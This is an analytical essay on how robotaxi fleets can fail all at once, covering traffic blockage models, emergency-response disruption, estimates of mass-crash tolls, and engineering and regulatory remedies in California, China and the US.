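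In a letter to developers dated 8 July, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system lacks an ability it needs even when no part is broken. It rejected the argument that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and told developers to concentrate their resources on the problem. It said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

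The letter doesn't say how many incidents or injuries there were, so it cannot show how often the cars cause harm. But it indicates that the regulator still had concerns despite low crash rates. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that a CNN investigation similarly concluded that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human drivers but also disrupt emergency services in ways that cities are still learning to handle.

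### When stopped cars cut a road network apart

A few stopped cars slow traffic down, but enough of them can prevent it from moving at all. Physicists study this kind of change with percolation models, which they first developed for questions such as whether water can get through porous rock. On a road, the moving cars are the water and the stopped cars are the rock. Traffic gets through as long as some path remains open.

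Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017), in *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, simulated a three-lane highway with human drivers and driverless cars. In simplified form, each car follows one rule:

acceleration = (preferred speed − current speed) / response time − push from the car ahead

The push is zero when the gap exceeds 58 metres and grows as the gap closes. Human drivers respond in 2 seconds and prefer different speeds, averaging about 65 mph. Driverless cars respond in 0.1 seconds and all prefer that average speed. Cars change lanes when doing so brings them and their neighbours closer to their preferred speeds. The researchers checked the simulated flow against video of real highways and traffic data from Los Angeles.

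They then imagined an attack that disables every driverless car at once. When half of the cars were driverless, the road's maximum flow fell by nearly 60%, and traffic stopped completely once there were more than 20 cars per kilometre of lane. Flow fell substantially once the disabled cars made up more than 10 to 20% of traffic. The best predictor of the disruption was the number of disabled cars per kilometre of lane. Human drivers could steer round scattered disabled cars, but nothing could pass when those cars happened to line up across all three lanes.

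A rough calculation shows why the number of lanes matters so much. Divide a kilometre of road into fifty sections of 20 metres, and suppose that a section is blocked if every lane in it contains a stopped car. If stopped cars are scattered at random with density D per kilometre of lane, the chance that a given lane is blocked in a given section is:

q = 1 − e^(−0.02 × D)

With L lanes in one direction, the chance of at least one complete blockage in the kilometre is 1 − (1 − q^L)^50.

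| Stopped cars per km of lane | One lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 86% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 81% | 26% |
| 20 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 84% |

The first row could represent San Francisco today. If Waymo's roughly 1,200 cars there all stopped, spread evenly over an assumed 3,000 kilometres of lane, there would be 0.4 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. They would block many narrow streets, but almost all wide ones would stay open. The second row represents a fleet five times as large, which would start to close two-lane roads too. Waymo plans to grow its fleet as a whole by that much by the end of 2027.

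Drivers can still reach a neighbourhood when one street is blocked if another street leads there. In 2019, Vivek, Yanni, Yunker and Silverberg extended the percolation approach to Manhattan's street network in *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles*. They estimated which streets a given number of disabled cars would block and how much of the network would stay connected. At rush hour, disabling about 20% of all cars would break the network into small islands, so that people could drive round a few blocks but not across town. Disabling about 10% would be enough to seriously hinder emergency vehicles.

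Those percentages are shares of all traffic, and no robotaxi company is close to them in a large city at rush hour. San Francisco's 1,200 Waymo cars would make up 10% of traffic only if 12,000 or fewer vehicles were on the road. The scenario therefore fits a future in which most cars are driverless, or an attack on many brands of connected car at once, better than it fits the failure of one operator today.

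The models simplify real roads. The 2017 model's highway is a straight road whose end joins its beginning, with no exits, junctions or hard shoulder, and nobody tows the disabled cars or drives round them on the pavement. These assumptions exaggerate the blockage. But the models also place stopped cars at random, while real robotaxis gather near stations, stadiums and their own depots. A fleet too small to divide a city could still close the streets around a hospital if enough of its cars were there. The models estimate when traffic stops flowing, but not how many people would die as a result.

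### Cars that keep moving

A faulty release could, in principle, make many cars drive dangerously within minutes. The faulty updates that Tesla sent out in 2021 and Waymo in 2025 led to no reported crashes. No operator is known to have had a failure that made most of its cars drive dangerously at once, which would need a trigger that reached most of them together and also defeated the systems that keep them from hitting things.

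A hostile command could cause a failure without any trigger on the road. In 2015, security researchers remotely took control of a Jeep's brakes, acceleration and steering, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States that might have had the same weakness. The researchers showed that many other vehicles shared the vulnerability, but they demonstrated control of only one. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a simultaneous takeover of robotaxis, and whether an attacker could get past a modern operator's defences is conjecture.

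Outsiders have already caused a stop failure without breaking into any car. Riley Walz, a San Francisco prankster, got 50 Waymo cars sent to one dead-end street, where they accumulated, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, compares the prank to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a computer service with requests. The prank required no skill at finding security weaknesses, but Hong also quotes Louay Abdelkader of the software company QNX, who thinks AI now lets attackers find them much faster. QNX sells software to carmakers and could benefit if they spent more on security.

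Some defences against motion failures could cause stop failures. Vivek and colleagues mention a proposal that a car should disable itself if it detects an intruder in its systems. This makes sense for one car, since a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one under an attacker's control. But if a whole fleet followed the rule at once, the result would be the mass stoppage in the 2017 model.

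### Hundreds of deaths at one blow

Perrow's standard for a catastrophe is hundreds of deaths in one accident. An extreme case gives a rough idea of whether a motion failure could meet that standard. Suppose a fault or an attacker makes every moving car in a fleet crash, at a time when 60% of the fleet is moving. In the IIHS data, about one in 184 human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes was in a fatal crash. The table applies that proportion to the cars that crash.

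| Cars in the fleet | Moving cars that crash | Fatal crashes expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (Waymo in San Francisco) | 720 | 4 |
| 4,500 (all of Waymo, late 2026) | 2,700 | 15 |
| 20,000 (Waymo's target for 2027) | 12,000 | 65 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 326 |

On these assumptions, a fleet would need about 60,000 cars to cause 200 fatal crashes. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes every moving car would crash, which no known software fault would cause. But it may understate how deadly the crashes would be, since an attacker could aim for crowds and hospitals might be unable to treat hundreds of people at once.

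The harm also depends on speed. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 65 mph has almost seven times as much as one at 25 mph. Keeping cars off freeways, as Waymo has done more than once in 2026, therefore reduces the worst harm a motion failure could do.

If one software release or command caused 300 fatal crashes across several cities, they could count as one accident or as 300, depending on whether the system is the fleet or the car. Counting them as one is more useful here, because a single city's share of the deaths would not show how dangerous the release or command was.

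Stopped cars would probably cause hundreds of deaths only during another disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that minutes matter in 80 of a city's emergency calls on an ordinary evening, that stopped robotaxis delay a quarter of them, and that each delay raises the patient's risk of death by five percentage points. We would expect one extra death. After an earthquake with 4,000 such calls, the same proportions would mean 50 deaths, and delays to every call would mean 200. Fallen buildings and abandoned human-driven cars would also block roads. But Koopman told Axios that the San Francisco blackout was "a preview" of what robotaxis would do in an earthquake, and they would then be failing when clear roads were needed most.

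The toll would also depend on how many people had no other way to travel. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* puts Waymo's share of San Francisco's rideshare market at over a quarter. Most residents still have other ways to travel, so losing the robotaxis for an evening is mainly an inconvenience. But if households gave up their cars and the city cut its bus services because robotaxis were cheap, the same stoppage during a wildfire could leave thousands of people unable to escape, even if every car had pulled over to the kerb.

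## Ways to loosen a fleet's coupling, and what they cost

A shared fault does more harm the more cars it reaches at once and the longer they block traffic. Engineers can reduce both. One of Perrow's remedies for dangerous systems is to redesign them for looser coupling, but he doubted that adding safety equipment would help much.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow too pessimistic. In their reading, he considers only one way to make a complex system safer, which is to add spare parts that take over when others fail. They agree with him that this redundancy often disappoints, because it protects against random breakdowns but not against a design error that the spare part shares, and it can make people overconfident. A safeguard can even cause an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents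 and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. Air traffic control is safe, according to Leveson and colleagues, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Engineers can also limit harm from an accident without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

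Leveson and colleagues also make the weaker objection that aircraft have few accidents although Perrow's chart puts them in the dangerous corner. The chart concerns system accidents, which are only a small share of all accidents. Their argument about design doesn't depend on this objection. However, they acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so each way of loosening a fleet's coupling has a drawback.

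### Getting out of traffic without a connection

A car that can pull off the road by itself depends less on cloud services and remote staff, and it doesn't block the cars behind it. But it needs a stored map, a list of possible stopping places and enough computing power on board to choose between them.

California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an operator must have a backup communications network and describe what its cars can do if the link fails. The operator must also describe how a car stops safely when its driving system fails, including by moving clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable". The state doesn't specify how often the cars must succeed. San Francisco's transit agency, SFMTA (2025), had objected to an earlier draft because it relied on general descriptions instead of documented performance.

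The backup network won't help if both mobile networks lose power in the same blackout, or if the operator's own servers fail, as may have happened in Wuhan. An analyst quoted by Wang called for more robust redundancy after that stoppage. A spare server would help if a machine had broken down, but probably not if both servers ran the same faulty software.

Pulling over can be dangerous, as the Cruise dragging showed. Under a good rule, a car that has only lost its connection would continue to a stopping place, while one that may have hit a person would stay still until somebody had checked. But the software would have to recognise which situation it was in, and Cruise's software misjudged the impact.

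### Fewer cars on each service

An operator can limit how many cars stop at once by dividing the fleet evenly among separate servers. If each server fails once a year, a fleet on one server stops completely once a year, while a fleet on ten servers has a tenth of its cars stop ten times a year. The same number of cars stop over the year, but the smaller stoppages block far fewer wide roads, because a road with several lanes closes only if stopped cars line up across all of them.

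The table uses the earlier model of randomly scattered cars and 20-metre sections of road. It assumes that a fleet-wide stoppage leaves two cars per kilometre of lane.

| Lanes in one direction | Closed sections per 100 km of road a year, one server | The same, ten servers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 8 | 0.8 |
| Three | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The chance that a section of road closes is roughly proportional to D^L, where D is the density of stopped cars and L is the number of lanes. Dividing the fleet into k groups gives k outages, each with density D/k, so the total number of closures falls by a factor of about k^(L − 1). The total does not fall on single-lane streets, although each outage closes fewer streets at once.

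This works only if the cars in each group are spread across the city. If each district had its own server, an outage would leave as many stopped cars per kilometre in that district as a failure of the whole fleet would.

More servers cost more to run, and engineers have to keep them consistent. The servers may still depend on one login system or one power supply. California's permit requirements don't limit how many cars may share a server, but the DMV can now reduce a company's daily fleet in a particular area if it has safety concerns. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV's only formal option in August 2023 was to suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut with Cruise.

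### Spare assistants and early suspension

Extra remote assistants reduce competition for help when many cars need it at once, but they have little to do on ordinary days. In the earlier example, 800 cars needed 80 assistants during a blackout but had only 40. Keeping another 40 on duty around the clock, at an assumed $25 an hour, would cost nearly $9 million a year, or about $11,000 per car. Changing the software so that cars ask for help less often, or having trained staff on call, would usually be cheaper.

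Suspending service early also saves assistants' time. If the queue grows by 20 requests a minute, an operator that stops taking new rides at 50 waiting requests acts after two and a half minutes. Waymo suspended rides in San Francisco about an hour after requests surged. A low threshold will cause some unnecessary suspensions, and passengers will lose their rides. The cars also need somewhere nearby to park.

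Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. In the blackout, one such call lasted 53 minutes. The requirement doesn't cover requests from the cars, so an operator could meet it by moving assistants to the telephones while hundreds of cars waited longer.

SFMTA had warned of related problems on 18 December 2025, two days before the blackout. The city had waited as long as 90 minutes for company staff to reach stopped cars, including when several cars were obstructing an emergency operation. SFMTA asked the state to limit how long companies could take to respond to stopped cars and to collect monthly figures on how quickly they answered emergency calls. The permit requirements adopted in April have companies certify that they can meet the 30-second limit, but set no time limit for removing a car.

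California also requires companies to report "immobilizations", and each report must state whether several of the company's cars were immobilized at the same time. This could give the public its first regular record of fleet failures. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. SFMTA pointed out that if a car waited half an hour for an assistant and then drove on, the stop wouldn't count. Of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout, perhaps as few as 63 would have met the definition.

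### Different software on the same streets

If a city's driverless cars run different software, a defect in one version affects only some of them. A staged release keeps cars on different versions for a few days or weeks. An operator could permanently maintain two versions, or a city could have several operators.

American cities have little of this diversity, since Waymo provides more than 95% of the country's robotaxi rides, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis*, think economies of scale may keep the market concentrated. They propose letting any qualified company enter the market and banning contracts that lock in customers or partners. Their main aim is to protect riders from a monopoly, but more competitors would also bring more kinds of software. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separately written programs would still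 share some faults.

The main drawback of running more than one version is that each has its own defects to discover. If a version contains 20 rare defects, and engineers learn of each only when it causes an incident, that version will produce at least 20 incidents before they have found them all. Two such versions with no defects in common would produce at least 40. Each incident would reveal a defect in only part of the fleet, but the public would face more of them. The operator would also have to test every change twice.

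California's DMV may immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. This power covers only the recalled cars, so an operator with two versions of the system might keep one running. But the state also forbids privately owned driverless cars to drive themselves until they have the latest validated updates, which makes their software more uniform.

Two UN regulations, in force since 2021, cover software updates and cybersecurity in the countries that apply them, including Japan and the EU's member states. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to track vehicle software and assess each update's effects before release. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement helps when an installation is interrupted, but not when an update installs correctly and contains a driving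 error, as Waymo's did before the school bus recall.

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess threats, including attacks on the servers their vehicles rely on. Neither regulation applies in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### Plans agreed with the city

Emergency planning can keep a fleet failure from disrupting ambulances and evacuation routes. In California, an emergency official can now send operators an electronic message that closes an area to their cars. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), operators must direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

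The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order, so the cars may take longer to get out. Cars also need a working connection to receive the order, and a car with an empty battery can't follow it. The measure is most useful before cars get stuck.

Fire crews also need to know whether a stopped driverless car is about to move. SFMTA describes firefighters who reached an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and found as many as five or six driverless cars close by. The firefighters couldn't tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they had to put up barriers to protect themselves and the patients. The DMV proposed requiring a status indicator visible from outside but dropped the idea after companies objected, and the adopted rules require one only inside the cabin.

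Cities currently bear part of the burden of dealing with stopped cars. At a March 2026 hearing, San Francisco's head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" (Fortune, 2026).

Smith and Wansley explain why companies are likely to prepare too little. A profitable fleet is sized for ordinary demand, and cars held back for a hurricane earn nothing in most years. Companies can't recover the cost by charging much more in a disaster, because most states prohibit price-gouging. California generally limits price increases on essential goods and services to 10% during a declared emergency.

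Under one proposal, emergency officials would decide how many vehicles a state's evacuation plans need, and regulators would divide the responsibility among companies by market share. The state could pay for the extra vehicles. In an evacuation, officials would temporarily control where robotaxis went, and rides out of the danger zone would be free. Companies would also have to take part in simulations that test their plans against flooded roads, lost communications, staff shortages and police directing traffic by hand.

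The simulations seem the most valuable part, because they could expose a dependence before it stranded anybody. Reserve robotaxis would be less reliable protection, since cars with the same software and servers could fail with the rest of the fleet. Smith and Wansley would also let companies provide buses with human drivers, which wouldn't depend on that software or those servers.

After the Wuhan stoppage, the Chinese ministries responsible for industry, public security and transport met. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) reported that on 14 April 2026 they told local governments to inspect their road tests and to analyse and correct the main problems. According to Bamboo Works, they also called for closer supervision of emergency response, and Apollo Go reportedly held safety drills and inspected its vehicles in Dongguan before resuming service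 there.

China has since drawn up national safety rules, effective 1 July 2027, for driverless cars and cars with a human backup driver. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that automated systems must be as safe as human drivers and must be possible to override. A car could meet both requirements and still stop along with a hundred others if their shared server failed.

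### An order to stop every car

Each of these plans may require somebody to stop the whole fleet, which raises Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Only staff at headquarters can see that a hundred cars have failed in the same minute, but it takes someone on the street to see that one of those cars is blocking the entrance to a fire station.

Leveson and colleagues describe a case in which local control works well. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, though not order one. This is safe because there is usually little other traffic, so the plane can fly round again. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't see enough to prevent this, so the airport needs procedures or runways that make an aborted landing safe.

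An order to stop a fleet is safe only if the cars have somewhere safe to stop. They could all halt at once in an empty car park, but on city streets the order could cause the stoppage that the operator wanted to prevent.

Headquarters could order the cars off the road but let each car select where to stop. Police and firefighters could move any car that stopped in a bad place. California's rules support part of this arrangement by requiring that remote staff be able to immobilise a car, move it as an emergency official directs or let the official move it.

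But the cars' own driving software may have failed. If a faulty update makes them drive into people, they need to stop immediately, even in a traffic lane. The operator therefore needs two orders, one to halt and one to clear the road, and must choose between them before it fully understands the problem. The wrong choice could make things worse, and an attacker who could send either order could disrupt a whole city.

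Perrow warned about this kind of added complexity, but the orders can still be useful. Leveson and colleagues recommend working out emergency responses in advance, with the whole system in view, and training people to carry them out. A fleet's staff could, for example, hold a drill to practise both orders on a small group of cars. Limiting how many cars one command can reach would also reduce the harm from a mistake or an attack, but it would slow the response when every car needed to stop.

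Regulators face a similar choice. Under the new rules, the DMV can restrict where and when a company operates and how many cars it runs, or require a person on board, without suspending its permit. For example, it can bar a company's cars from freeways but still let them serve city streets.

### Letting every car learn from one crash

The strongest objection to loosening a fleet's coupling is that uniformity saves lives, because one update can correct a mistake in every car, which is impossible with human drivers. If looser coupling slows these updates, it may cause more injuries than it prevents.

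This objection applies mainly to software diversity. An operator can divide its servers, hire more assistants and give each car a way out of traffic while still sending the same repair to the whole fleet. Even with two different versions, engineers can use one incident to improve both, although they have to check and repair each separately.

Aleksandar Bauranov's article in Issues in Science and Technology shows that the learning is less complete than the objection assumes. In the two years after the Cruise dragging, robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Passengers repeatedly opened doors into traffic, and Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. Bauranov concludes that each company treats its failures as its own problem, so the same kinds of accident happen again at other companies.

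Bauranov gives no rates, so we can't tell from the examples whether such accidents are becoming rarer per mile. The school bus violations happened within one company, which suggests incomplete repairs as well as poor information sharing. Since Waymo provides nearly all robotaxi rides in the US, most repeated accidents there will probably involve its own cars, whatever its rivals learn.

Bauranov contrasts this with aviation. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic after ice disabled its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots held the plane in a stall. Airlines worldwide then had to train pilots to handle high-altitude stalls. Airbus replaced the sensors on its A330 and A340 jets, and other manufacturers tested their own.

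The US aviation regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which defines an unsafe condition and requires each operator to show that it has dealt with the problem. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have a similar power over driverless cars. If one company's car dragged a person, for example, every company would have to test for the same danger and correct any weakness by a deadline. NHTSA would specify what the car must not do, and each company would write its own software, so the fix would not put the same code, and the same new mistakes, into every fleet.

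This method would be slower than copying one repair, and some companies might fix the problem badly. Aviation's record doesn't prove that the method would work as well on roads, because better engines, navigation and training also made flying safer. But robotaxi crashes are usually easier to investigate than plane crashes, because the cars' cameras and logs record what happened. In the Air France crash, investigators spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching for the wreck.

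NHTSA would need new authority from Congress to issue such directives. It would also need staff to enforce them, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. In May 2026, when Fortune reported on the issue, the United States had no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety, and a bill to create one was still a draft.
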